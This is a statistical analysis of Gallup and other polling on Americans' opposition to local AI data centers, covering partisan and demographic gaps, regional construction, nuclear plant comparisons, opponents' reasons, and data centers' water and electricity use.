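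| Pollution of rivers, lakes and reservoirs | 50% |
| Environmental impact of AI data centers | 46% |
| Global warming or climate change | 44% |
| Loss of tropical rainforests | 41% |
| Air pollution | 40% |
| Extinction of plant and animal species | 37% |

Respondents worry about data centers roughly as much as they do about global warming, which environmental groups have campaigned on for decades. The three problems that rank higher all involve water. Some respondents may also have been thinking about water when they answered the data center question, both the water used for cooling and their own tap water.

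Republicans worry less than Democrats about all eight problems. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal ranges from 6% for global warming to 38% for drinking water, and is 27% for data centers.

The parties are also closer on data centers than on the environment in general:

| Worry a great deal about | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the environment | 67% | 15% | 52 |
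| Environmental impact of AI data centers | 56% | 27% | 29 |

The gap is smaller partly because Republicans worry more about data centers than about the environment as a whole, and partly because Democrats do the opposite. The 12-point difference among Republicans exceeds its margin of error of at most 10 points. At least some Republicans who are not very worried about "the environment" become worried when an interviewer mentions data centers.

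One reason may be that a data center is a local and visible problem. People can picture polluted drinking water, the Republicans' biggest worry on the list, in their own homes more easily than global warming. Republicans may also associate "the environment" with causes and politicians they dislike, but have no such associations with a large building on nearby farmland. Even so, the word "environment" was common in both parties' responses in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, although much more so in Democrats'.

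Another possible reason is that data centers are a new issue. The parties took years to move so far apart on global warming. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried about it a great deal. Since 2017, the averages have been 69% and 11%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The share of Republicans who thought human pollution was the main cause of rising temperatures fell from 52% in 2001 to 28% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 72% to 90%. Opinion on data centers might divide in the same way if the parties take clearer positions, but one poll can't show a trend.

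The two questions also came from different lists, which may explain part of the contrast. Gallup asks about the quality of the environment among "problems facing the country", alongside inflation, crime and immigration. It asked about data centers among environmental problems only. Someone who thinks the environment matters less than crime might express little worry in the national list and more when every item is environmental.

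### How much of the party gap could worry explain?

Democrats worry more about the environment than Republicans do, and people who worry about it are more likely to oppose data centers. Democrats would therefore be more opposed than Republicans even if party itself had no effect. The opposition rates of 78% and 52% allow a rough estimate of that difference.

The estimate requires the share of each party that worried a great deal or a fair amount about environmental quality in March 2026. Gallup's article on national worries gives only the shares who worried a great deal, 67% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans. The calculation below therefore uses Gallup's March 2025 survey, in which 94% of Democrats, 73% of independents and 49% of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount.

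The calculation assumes that these shares were still about right a year later. It also assumes that worried people oppose data centers at the same rate of 78% whatever their party, and that unworried people all oppose them at 52%. For Democrats, the predicted opposition is then:

0.94 × 78 + 0.06 × 52 = 76.4%

The same sum for the other groups gives the following results.

| Group | Worried, March 2025 | Predicted opposition | Actual opposition, March 2026 |
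|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 94% | 76% | 75% |
| Independents | 73% | 71% | 74% |
| Republicans | 49% | 65% | 63% |

The predicted gap between Democrats and Republicans in total opposition is 11.7 points, and Gallup found a gap of 12. On these assumptions, environmental worry could account for nearly the whole gap. Worry about energy could account for only about 2 points of it.

The close match is partly luck. Given sampling error in the opposition rates and the 2025 shares, the predicted gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 16 points, and the actual gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Worry could therefore explain all of the party gap or only part of it.

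Using year-old shares probably matters less. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who worried a great deal fell from 72% to 67% among Democrats and from 19% to 15% among Republicans. If the people who left that group had all stopped being worried, the predicted gap would shrink slightly, to 11.4 points. If they had moved to "a fair amount", it would not change. Larger shifts in the missing answer would have more effect, because every 10-point change in the difference in worry between the parties changes the prediction by 2.6 points.

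This calculation should use the 45-point party gap in the share who worried at least a fair amount in 2025, because the 78% figure applies to everyone who worries at least that much. The 52-point gap covers only great worry, and multiplying it by the 26-point difference in opposition would give 13.5 points, more than the gap to be explained.

The estimate covers only total opposition. Gallup did not publish strong opposition by level of environmental worry, so the same calculation is not possible for the 17-point party gap in strong opposition, which is better established than the gap in total opposition.

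### Does the estimate depend on party in disguise?

Party could explain part of the 26-point gap, because the worried group contains more Democrats and fewer Republicans than the unworried group. If worry had no effect and everyone opposed data centers at the rate of their party, opposition would be 72.3% among the worried and 68.6% among the unworried, based on the 2025 worry shares and Gallup's 2025 averages for the size of each party.

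That is a gap of about 4 points, far smaller than the 26 that Gallup found, so party alone can't explain the difference between worried and unworried people. The two must also differ substantially within at least one of the party groups. If that difference is the same size in all three, it has to be about 26 points to fit the published figures, which means that accounting for party hardly changes the estimate.

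But the difference may not be the same in every party. Suppose 63% of Republicans were opposed whether or not they worried about the environment. The published totals would still add up if opposition were about 41% among unworried Democrats and independents and 86% among worried independents. In that case, making Republicans as worried as Democrats would not raise their opposition. It seems unlikely that worry strongly affects independents' views but not Republicans', but Gallup's published tables don't rule it out.

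### Why this does not prove cause

Even a strong connection within each party would not prove that worry causes opposition, because opposition could also lead to worry. Someone who dislikes a plan for a nearby data center because of the traffic or the size of the building may start paying attention to its water use and become worried about the environment.

Opposition to data centers is more likely to have influenced answers about their environmental impact than answers about the environment in general. Someone who dislikes data centers for any reason can easily express that by saying they worry about the impact. And because this question came first in the interview, some respondents may have opposed a data center to be consistent with their earlier answer. General worry about the environment is much older than the dispute over AI. In 2001, 77% of adults worried about the environment at least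 a fair amount, slightly more than in 2025. Data centers can't have created most of that worry, although they could have increased it for some people.

Party may also affect both worry about the environment and opposition to data centers. A Republican who trusts Trump might worry less about the environment and welcome the data centers he promotes. Views of the environment, like views of other national problems, depend partly on who is president. In March 2026, 60% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats thought the quality of the environment was getting better.

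However, the gap between the parties on the environment is more lasting than the gaps on many other issues. Throughout Gallup's surveys since 2001, Republicans have rated environmental quality much higher than Democrats have. Democrats' ratings tend to improve somewhat under a Democratic president, but the share who call the environment excellent or good has never exceeded 42%, compared with 63% of Republicans in 2026. So at least part of the difference in environmental worry existed before Trump began promoting data centers, and could have shaped how each party's voters reacted to them.

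Differences within parties are harder to control for. If MAGA Republicans, the Trump voters most favorable to a local data center, also worry less about the environment, then loyalty to Trump could explain some of the link between worry and opposition among Republicans. Among Democrats and independents, distrust of large companies might explain some of the link, by making people both more worried about pollution and less willing to have a technology company nearby.

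Something about the environment in particular seems to matter, beyond a general tendency to worry. People who worry more about everything might say they worry about the environment and also object to any large project near their homes. But if this were the main explanation, worry about energy should separate opponents from supporters about as well as worry about the environment does, and the energy gap is only 8 points.

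Comparing worried and unworried people within each party would be a better test than any calculation from the published totals. Gallup has the individual answers this requires, but too few from some groups. If 6% of Democrats were unworried, as in 2025, the March sample would have included only about 16 unworried Democrats, and a percentage based on so few people would have a margin of error of more than 30 points. Republicans would be easier to study because they divide almost evenly, with about 135 people on each side. But the gap between worried and unworried Republicans would still have to be around 15 points to exceed sampling error.

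## Do sex, age, race, education, income and region make a difference?

Environmental worry separates opponents of AI data centers from supporters better than any demographic trait in Gallup's survey. At least 63% of people in every demographic group oppose a data center in their area. Jones reports that women are more likely than men to be strongly opposed, but finds no meaningful difference in total opposition by age, race, education, income or whether people live in a city, a suburb or the countryside. He does not discuss strong opposition by race, education or income, where some gaps are nearly as wide as the one between women and men.

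The table combines the topline from Gallup with the regional figures in Jones's article, which cover only total opposition.

| Group | Strong opposition | Total opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | 76% |
| Men | 43% | 68% |
| Ages 18 to 34 | 49% | 74% |
| Ages 35 to 54 | 51% | 73% |
| Ages 55 and over | 47% | 69% |
| White | 52% | 73% |
| Non-white | 42% | 69% |
| College graduates | 50% | 72% |
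| Some college | 54% | 72% |
| High school or less | 43% | 70% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 46% | 71% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 54% | 74% |
| $100,000 and over | 44% | 67% |
| Midwest | not published | 76% |
| South | not published | 75% |
| East | not published | 68% |
| West | not published | 63% |

Testing these gaps requires guessing each group's size, as it did for the parties. The margins below assume 500 women and 500 men, 600 white and 400 non-white adults, and 330 people in each age, education and income group. The racial split follows from Gallup's figures, because 52% of white adults and 42% of non-white adults average to the national 48% if about 60% of the sample is white.

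| Comparison | Strong opposition: gap | Margin | Total opposition: gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 12 | ±8 | 8 | ±7 |
| White and non-white | 10 | ±8 | 4 | ±8 |
| Some college and high school or less | 11 | ±10 | 2 | ±9 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 and $100,000 or more | 10 | ±10 | 7 | ±9 |
| Ages 18 to 34 and 55 or over | 2 | ±10 | 5 | ±9 |

### Women and men

The 12-point gap between women and men in strong opposition is the best supported of these differences. If the sexes did not differ, a survey of this size would show a gap that large about once in 300 times. That is just rare enough to be statistically significant after correcting for all 14 comparisons in Gallup's crosstab.

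The 8-point gap between men and women in total opposition is weaker evidence of a difference. A gap that large would appear by chance about once in 33 times, and rounding could have added up to 2 points. The gap in support is larger, at 11 points with a margin of error of 7, with 31% of men and 20% of women favoring a data center. Women were slightly more likely to give no opinion, so comparing only opposition misses some of the difference.

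Party explains little of the gap between women and men in strong opposition. Women are more likely than men to be Democrats, but even if the Democratic share were 10 points higher among women and the Republican share 10 points lower, the 17-point party gap in strong opposition would put women only about 2 points above men. Concern about the environment may explain more, since 75% of women and 66% of men worry at least a fair amount about data centers' environmental impact.

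### Race, education, income and age

White and non-white adults are about equally likely to favor a data center (25% and 26%), but white opponents are more often strongly opposed. Chance alone would produce the 10-point gap in strong opposition in about one survey in 60, so the gap is probably real but needs support from another survey.

The obvious explanations don't account for white adults' greater opposition. White adults are more likely than others to be Republicans, which should make them less opposed. They are about as likely as non-white adults to worry a great deal about data centers' environmental impact (46% and 48%). They also don't seem generally readier to choose the strongest answer, since non-white adults chose it more often on the nuclear plant question, by 40% to 30%. Gallup's non-white column also combines several racial groups whose views may differ.

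People with some college are more strongly opposed than both college graduates and people with less education, though the gap barely exceeds its margin of error. Strong opposition is also highest in the middle income group, at 54%, compared with 46% and 44% in the groups on either side. Many people with some college also have middle incomes, so the two gaps could partly reflect the same difference.

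Middle-income adults also worry more about data centers' environmental impact. Among those with household incomes of $50,000 to $100,000, 54% worry a great deal, compared with 37% of those with higher incomes. That 17-point gap is well above its 10-point margin of error. But it adds less support than it seems to, because the same people answered both questions. If Gallup happened to reach too many worried middle-income people, both gaps would appear.

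Of the 11 demographic comparisons on strong opposition, only those by sex, race and education show gaps larger than their margins of error. The income gap is about equal to its margin. These four gaps are unlikely to all be due to chance, but only the gap between women and men is large enough to trust without other evidence.

Age makes the least difference. The three age groups differ by at most 4 points on strong opposition and 5 points on total opposition. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found opposition highest among younger adults in its summer survey.

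### Does opposition follow construction?

Jones describes opposition as slightly lower in the West and East than in the Midwest and South. Opposition in the West is 13 points lower than in the Midwest and 12 points lower than in the South, gaps about as big as the one between Democrats and Republicans. If the sample included 210 Midwesterners, 385 Southerners and 240 Westerners, roughly each region's share of adults, the margins of error for these gaps are about 11 and 10 points, respectively. The East does not clearly differ from any other region.

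One reason for this pattern could be that people object most where companies are building most. In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) of the Pew Research Center used an industry database as of February 19 to count more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 planned ones. The planned sites include those under construction and "land banked" ones, where a developer holds land for later. Pew was still using this count in November, in Hatfield's (2026) *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*.

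| Region | Total opposition | Operating | Planned | Planned as share of operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 76% | 655 | 419 | 64% |
| South | 75% | 1,209 | 754 | 62% |
| East (Northeast in Pew's count) | 68% | 397 | 106 | 27% |
| West | 63% | 807 | 277 | 34% |

Opposition fits planned growth in data centers better than the number already operating. The two regions where the number of sites is due to grow fastest are the most opposed. The West has the second most operating sites and is the least opposed. Electricity demand in the Midwest is growing too. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) cites projections that data centers' energy needs will more than double in Illinois by 2030 and triple in Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin.

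Still, four regions are too few to test the idea. Even if construction had no effect on opinion, the two fastest-growing regions would be the two most opposed one time in six. The regions may not match exactly, because Jones does not list the states in Gallup's "East". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Regions and Divisions of the United States* puts Maryland and Delaware in the South, but a pollster could reasonably count them as eastern. The industry database also counts a small site the same as an enormous one, and includes data centers that have little to do with AI.

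Construction varies even more within regions than between them. Virginia, Texas and Georgia have 598 of the South's 754 planned sites, or nearly 80%, while Florida has eight. Most Southerners live outside those three states, so the South's 75% can't come only from people with a project in their own state. News coverage may have spread the dispute beyond the places where data centers are being built. To separate the effect of news coverage from that of nearby construction, a pollster would need to match respondents' addresses to a map of proposed sites.

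About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and another 4% live that close to a planned one but not an operating one. Using Pew's January survey, Seets and Radde found that people in these areas had about the same views as everyone else on how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. This is evidence against the idea that living nearby turns people against data centers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a new proposal, because people who live near only a planned site made up less than a tenth of the "nearby" group, so a strong reaction among them would hardly show in the average.

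### Cities and rural areas

Seets and Radde found that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39% of planned sites are in counties that have no data center yet.

Rural residents therefore have more reason than before to expect a project near them, yet Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition between rural and more urban areas. However, in a February survey of about 1,000 adults reported by Investigate Midwest, rural residents had the highest average level of concern about data centers. They were most concerned about rising electricity costs, followed by the loss of farmland and the overuse of water.

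Both results could be right. A person can be more concerned about data centers without being more likely to oppose one, especially when most people everywhere already oppose them. Rural areas are also more Republican, which would tend to lower opposition there and could offset local worries. Gallup's survey may also have been too small to detect a difference. If 200 of its 1,000 respondents lived in rural areas, a gap of less than about 9 points between them and everyone else would be within sampling error. Jones gives no percentages for urbanicity, so readers can't check how close the groups were.

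### How the same groups see a nuclear plant

Far fewer people opposed a nuclear plant in their area (53%) than a data center, but opposition to the nuclear plant varied more between demographic groups. The table shows total opposition to each project.

| Group | Data center | Nuclear plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76% | 67% | 9 |
| Men | 68% | 38% | 30 |
| Ages 18 to 34 | 74% | 47% | 27 |
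| Ages 35 to 54 | 73% | 49% | 24 |
| Ages 55 and over | 69% | 59% | 10 |
| White | 73% | 49% | 24 |
| Non-white | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| Under $50,000 | 71% | 56% | 15 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 74% | 60% | 14 |
| $100,000 and over | 67% | 45% | 22 |

Women are 29 points more likely than men to oppose a nuclear plant, but only 8 points more likely to oppose a data center. Sex clearly matters more for nuclear plants, because the 21-point difference between these gaps would have a margin of error of about 11 points even if Gallup had asked separate samples about the two projects.

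Men are 30 points more opposed to a data center than to a nuclear plant, while women are 9 points more opposed, so men account for most of the extra opposition to data centers. Women are also concerned about data centers, but the larger question is why so many men who would accept a nuclear plant object to a data center.

The gap between women and men may be smaller for data centers than for nuclear plants partly because opposition to data centers is higher overall, which leaves less room for a gap. But the gap is still much smaller when measured in odds (the share opposed divided by the share not opposed), which allow for this. Women's odds of opposing a nuclear plant are 3.3 times men's (67/33 compared with 38/62), while their odds of opposing a data center are 1.5 times men's (76/24 compared with 68/32).

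The age and race patterns differ between nuclear plants and data centers. Adults 55 and over are the most opposed to a nuclear plant, 12 points more than the youngest group, but they are slightly less opposed to a data center than the other age groups. Non-white adults are 10 points more likely than white adults to be strongly opposed to a nuclear plant and 10 points less likely to be strongly opposed to a data center. That reversal is too large to be chance, although each gap is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

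No demographic group in Gallup's tables comes close to favoring a data center. By contrast, men favor a local nuclear plant by 60% to 38%, and people in households with incomes of $100,000 or more favor one by 54% to 45%.

### Why women might see more risk

The nuclear gap between men and women reflects opinions of nuclear power in general as well as of living near it. In the same survey, 61% of men and 31% of women wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. Of the people who want more emphasis on it, 71% also favor a plant nearby, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

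This difference between men and women is old and widespread. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that 74% of men and 44% of women favored more nuclear plants, and men were more supportive in both parties. In an earlier Pew survey, men were more favorable than women in 18 of 20 places. Bisconti Research's *Understanding and Bridging the Gender Gap* (2024) reports that 63% of men and 43% of women favored nuclear energy in 1983, compared with 85% and 70% in 2024. Bisconti finds higher support than Pew does, so its trend is more useful than its levels.

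Researchers have not settled on why men and women differ. Freudenburg and Davidson (2007) noted that studies of nuclear facilities had consistently found a difference without making the reason clear. The most common explanation was traditional family roles, with men thinking more about the economy and women, particularly mothers, more about their family's health and safety. Freudenburg and Davidson also pointed out that women's roles had been changing as more women earned an income.

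An explanation based on health and safety would fit the wider gap on nuclear plants. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of people who opposed more nuclear power gave safety as their main reason, including the risk of a catastrophe. Data centers can't melt down, and complaints about them tend to involve water, electric bills, noise and land, which people can object to without being especially cautious about danger. If this explanation is right, men who consider a nuclear plant safe enough may still oppose a data center over higher electric bills.

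Attitudes toward AI itself could contribute to the gap between women and men on data centers. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* reports that women were more skeptical of AI than men in a November 2023 survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. Asked on a ten-point scale whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 (NDTV, *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*). The researchers linked the difference to women's greater general aversion to risk and their greater exposure to possible harms from AI, such as losing a job (Northeastern Global News, 2026).

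A half-point difference on a ten-point scale is small, which would fit the modest gap on data centers. However, the respondents came from an opt-in panel, answered more than two years before Gallup's survey, and were asked about AI rather than data centers. No one has tested whether distrust of AI explains why women are more strongly opposed to data centers.

Race complicates any explanation based on sex alone. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a survey of 1,275 white and 214 non-white adults. White women saw much higher risks than white men did, but non-white women and men had similar views. White men saw less risk than every other group, a pattern later researchers called the "white male effect". If biology were the main reason for the difference between the sexes, we would expect the same difference among non-white adults.

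Gallup's nuclear results loosely fit that pattern, since men and white adults are both less opposed to a plant, but its data center results do not. If non-white women and men were equally likely to be strongly opposed to a data center, at 42%, then about 64% of white women and 44% of white men would have to be strongly opposed to match the published totals. White men would then be close to non-white adults, and white women would be the unusual group. Gallup could check this by publishing its results for men and women of each race.

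*Gender and life-stage dependent reactions to the risk of radioactive contamination*, a Swedish survey experiment, cites a study in which men and women perceived risk very similarly, differing least on technological systems. Its researchers linked the similarity to greater social equality. Most earlier work had found women more worried and more risk-averse, so the result is an exception, but it supports a social explanation over a fixed difference between the sexes.

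### Would people rather have the nuclear plant?

Gallup's survey does not show which project an individual respondent would choose if one had to be built, because interviewers asked about each project separately. It does show that more people object to a data center, and that more object strongly (48% compared with 34%).

Based on the published totals, between 18% and 47% of adults oppose a data center but not a nuclear plant, and between 24% and 53% oppose both. The survey contains no ranking from people who oppose both, and some of them might find the reactor much worse. Two people who answer "strongly oppose" also may not feel equally strongly.

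Opposition to data centers is 18 points higher than opposition to a local nuclear plant, partly because nuclear power has recently become more popular. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 53% in 2026, the lowest of Gallup's six readings. It was highest in 2001 and 2005, at 63%, and compared with those readings, opposition to data centers would be only 8 points higher.

A community might face a nuclear plant and a data center at once. According to the Pew Research Center, technology companies have shown interest in restarting closed nuclear plants, including Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa, to power large AI data centers. People who would accept a plant that supplies the country, as in Gallup's question, might feel differently about one that mainly served a nearby data center.

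## Why do opponents object?

Opponents of AI data centers most often object to the resources the buildings use. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their view in their own words, half mentioned water, energy, land or another resource. No other type of reason came up even half as often.

The main shares in the table come from Jones. The smaller categories and some of the examples come from two news reports on Gallup's results, Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* and the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

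| Reason | Share of opponents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Use of resources | 50% | Water (18%), energy (18%), loss of farmland, forest or wildlife, harm to the environment in general |
| Quality of life | 22% | Property values, traffic, population growth, health, the size of the site |
| Costs | 20% | Utility bills, cost of living, the cost of building data centers |
| Pollution | 16% | Noise, air, water, light, heat |
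| Negative views of AI | 14% | General dislike of the technology |
| Specific concerns about AI | 13% | Misuse, ethics, privacy, relying on it too much |
| Jobs | 12% | AI replacing human workers |

The Washington Times (2026) also lists 14% for "economic impacts", separately from the 20% for living costs. It does not explain how the two categories differ, and the 14% may include people worried about jobs.

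The sample includes roughly 1,460 opponents, so a share near 20% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Opponents clearly cite resources most often, but quality of life and costs are too close to rank.

### How pollsters sort written answers

To turn written replies into percentages, a pollster reads a batch of them and draws up a list of categories. Coders then put each reply into every category it fits. Someone who writes "It would drain our wells and raise my electric bill" counts under both resources and costs, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The seven in the table add up to 147%, or about one and a half reasons per opponent.

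The totals depend on how Gallup grouped the answers. It counted the loss of farmland as a resource problem, but put people who would prefer another use for the land under quality of life. It also separated pollution from resources, although Jones describes the two as related. Combined, pollution and resources would cover between 50% and 66% of opponents, depending on how many people mentioned both. Environmental reasons are therefore at least as common as the resource total, which fits the large gap in opposition between people who worry about the environment and people who don't.

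At most 36% of opponents mentioned water or energy (the total if nobody mentioned both). At least another 14% gave some other reason in the resources category.

### Two misreadings of the results

GovTech reported that 50% of opponents named strain on local resources as their "biggest concern", but Gallup did not ask anyone to rank their reasons. A person who mainly objects to noise but also mentions water is counted in the 50%.

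Fortune (2026) wrote that one in five opponents pointed to higher utility bills. But the category behind that figure also includes the general cost of living and the cost of building data centers, which could involve taxpayers' money, so the share who mentioned utility bills could be well below 20%. Some of the 18% who mentioned energy, though, may have been thinking of their electric bills without mentioning them.

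Gallup has not published opponents' reasons by party. The party columns in its topline come from the March survey, which did not ask for reasons. The published results therefore can't show whether Republicans think more about bills and Democrats more about the environment, although Democrats used the word "environment" more often in the University of Virginia's survey. If the April sample had the same party split as the March one, it included about 350 Republican and 415 Democratic opponents, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points in how often each group mentioned water.

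### Reasons that people leave out

Someone who writes only about water may also care about noise, traffic and bills. The University of Virginia asked people whether quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources had each influenced their judgment. Close to 80% of both opponents and supporters said they had considered all five.

Energy bills also look more important when a pollster asks about them directly. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites Pew's finding that 39% of Americans think data centers harm the environment and 38% think they raise home energy costs. Pew's figures include people who don't oppose data centers, so individual percentages can't be compared directly with Gallup's. But the two concerns are almost equally common in Pew's survey, while the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned resources far more often than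 costs.

Gallup's 22% may also understate the importance of quality of life. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which people's expectations about life in their community shaped support more than any other factor. "Quality of life" can include noise, pollution and jobs as well as traffic, and people answering in their own words are more likely to name one of these than to use the general term.

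Koyama and colleagues studied the arguments people make when no pollster is asking. They collected 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments about data centers, used an AI model to identify the posts that opposed the centers, and grouped the arguments by topic. The largest group, at 42.8%, concerned the use and scarcity of resources. Another 34.2% concerned secrecy and disputes over how companies and officials choose sites, a complaint that is not among Gallup's main categories.

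The Reddit result provides only limited support for Gallup's. Reddit users are not a random sample of Americans, and the researchers told the model to classify posts expressing concern about water or electricity as opposition, which would raise the share of resource arguments among "opponents". Still, the secrecy complaints show that people may object to how a company gets approval as well as to the building itself.

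Objections to AI are harder to measure. Zeale concludes that the opposition comes from concern about the environment and quality of life "rather than objections to AI itself". But three categories in the table involve AI, and together they could cover between 14% and 39% of opponents, depending on how much they overlap. Axios describes data centers as a stand-in for broader anger about AI. Gallup's results suggest this is true of some opponents, but most gave reasons that would apply to any building that used as much water, power and land.

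### Water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, explain that the process has two stages, one inside the building and one that releases the heat outdoors. In a data center with cooling towers, it works as follows:

1. Air or a closed loop of liquid carries heat away from the servers. This uses almost no water because the same liquid circulates again and again.
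2. The heat passes into a separate stream of water, which flows to the cooling towers.
3. Air moves through the towers and makes some of the water evaporate. Evaporation takes heat with it, and the remaining water goes back to collect more.
4. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator drains some of it and adds fresh water, usually from the public supply.

Data centers can also use dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, with fans blowing outside air over hot pipes. These evaporate no water but need more electricity. Technology companies report that water-cooled data centers use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, particularly in summer. People who object to water use may therefore want different designs from those who object to energy use. Many newer sites use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporative cooling on the hottest days.

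The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) estimates that U.S. data centers directly consume 17 billion to 19 billion gallons of water a year, meaning that the water does not return to its source, usually because it evaporates. That is only about 1% of the water that customers of public systems consume nationally. Han and colleagues expect data centers' consumption to reach 60 billion to 110 billion gallons by 2030, or 4% to 7% of the public total, if cooling becomes no more efficient. If efficiency improves rapidly, it could be about half that.

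Power plants use much more water to supply data centers with electricity than the data centers use for cooling. The Water Foundation cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for this indirect use in 2023. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls it "the real elephant in the pool". Han and colleagues note, however, that most of this water is not drinking water. Drawing it can affect a river near a distant power plant without reducing the supply to homes near the data center.

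Water withdrawals vary widely between data centers. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles figures for 65 facilities around the world, mostly from Google's and Microsoft's reports and the study by Han and colleagues. Average withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. Withdrawals include both the water a facility consumes and the water it later returns.

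| Building | Water withdrawn per day |
|---|---|
| Large office building, average | 18,000 gallons |
| Large hospital, average | 74,000 gallons |
| Data center, median of 65 | 121,000 gallons |
| Three data centers with the highest use, average | 3.1 million gallons |

Industry representatives have argued that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample of 65 facilities, 91% used more. The claims only partly conflict, because those facilities are probably all large, while the industry's claim covers data centers in general. The office figures are also from 2012. But the larger facilities are more relevant to Gallup's question, since companies are building more of them to support AI.

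Data centers also return less water than most other customers. A typical facility in the sample consumed 74% of the water it withdrew, compared with about 12% on average for public water supplies. If a home and a data center each take 1,000 gallons, a downstream community may get back around 900 gallons from the home and 260 from the data center.

A yearly total can hide the problem that matters most to a local water system, which has to supply enough on the hottest day. Engineers measure this with a peaking factor:

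peaking factor = highest daily use ÷ average daily use

Han and colleagues describe a planned data center in Wisconsin that would use only about 23,000 gallons of water on an average day but requested capacity for 700,000. The requested capacity is about 30 times the average use, a ratio known as the peaking factor. Hospitals usually have a peaking factor below 3. The Wisconsin site would need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year, but the town's pipes and treatment plant must be able to meet the demand during those hours.

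Some communities don't have that much capacity to spare. In 2025, a project in Newton County, Georgia, requested about 6 million gallons of water a day, more than the existing system could supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said.

According to Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy, operators call fears about water overblown but accept that concern about electricity is warranted. ITIF argues that new cooling technology can keep hotter and more tightly packed chips cool with little or no water. That may be true of some designs, but a site with "closed-loop cooling" can still use water. The term can refer to the loop that cools the servers, while the equipment outdoors still evaporates water. One new data center in Indiana has a closed loop but has also reserved 8 million gallons a day for cooling in very hot weather.

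Water is mainly a local issue because it is expensive and difficult to move long distances. A project's effect depends on the climate, the cooling system and the spare capacity of the local supply. Among the 12 companies that Han and colleagues examined, direct water consumption in 2024 ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. Even a data center with efficient cooling can strain the supply in a dry area. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of construction since 2022 has been in places with high water stress.

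Residents often lack the figures they need to judge a proposal. Trygve M. (2026) points out in *Analyst Notes*, a column from the data publisher USAFacts, that the federal government has limited information on data centers' water use and that local records are scattered. Companies rarely disclose the peak demand of individual sites, so even a published annual total may leave out the number a water utility needs most.

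### Electricity

Servers run day and night, so a data center draws a lot of power at all hours. A household can use less when everyone is asleep, but an AI company may train a model for weeks without stopping. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that an AI server draws about 20% of its maximum power even when idle.

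Cooling and other equipment add to the load. In Han and colleagues' study, large technology companies needed about 0.11 kilowatt-hours for the rest of the building for each kilowatt-hour their servers used in 2024, while companies that rent out data center space needed 0.35.

A data center's steady load is fairly easy for a utility to predict, but it continues when other customers need the most power. On a hot afternoon, the data center needs more cooling than usual while households turn on their air conditioners, so the grid must have enough power plants and lines to serve them all at once.

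The other difficulty is how much electricity data centers use. The Washington Examiner reports that one megawatt can supply 400 to 900 homes. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center would use as much electricity as 40,000 to 90,000 homes, and some planned AI sites are several times larger.

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of U.S. electricity. They multiplied the number of servers and other machines in operation by the power each type draws, then added the electricity for cooling and other building systems. The total includes data centers that do work other than AI but excludes cryptocurrency mining.

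The central estimate is that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a full range of 9.5% to 15.3%. They would account for about a third of the growth in U.S. electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and other customers would account for the rest.

Forecasts for 2030 are uncertain because they depend on how many AI chips companies install and how hard they run them. Analysts have revised their estimates of chip shipments several times. If AI servers that answer users' requests run harder than expected and draw more power while idle, the 2030 total would be about 20% higher. If companies install 15% fewer AI chips, it would be about 11% lower.

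A national share doesn't show how much of the electricity data centers use in states that have many of them. Cooley and Shimabuku cite estimates that data centers used nearly 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, compared with 2.8% of New York's. Hatfield reports that 89% of existing data centers are within five miles of another, so several large loads can depend on the same power lines and substations.

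Data centers can affect people who live far from them. Residents around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, don't know where all their power will come from after May 2027 because their current supplier has decided to focus on serving data centers, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

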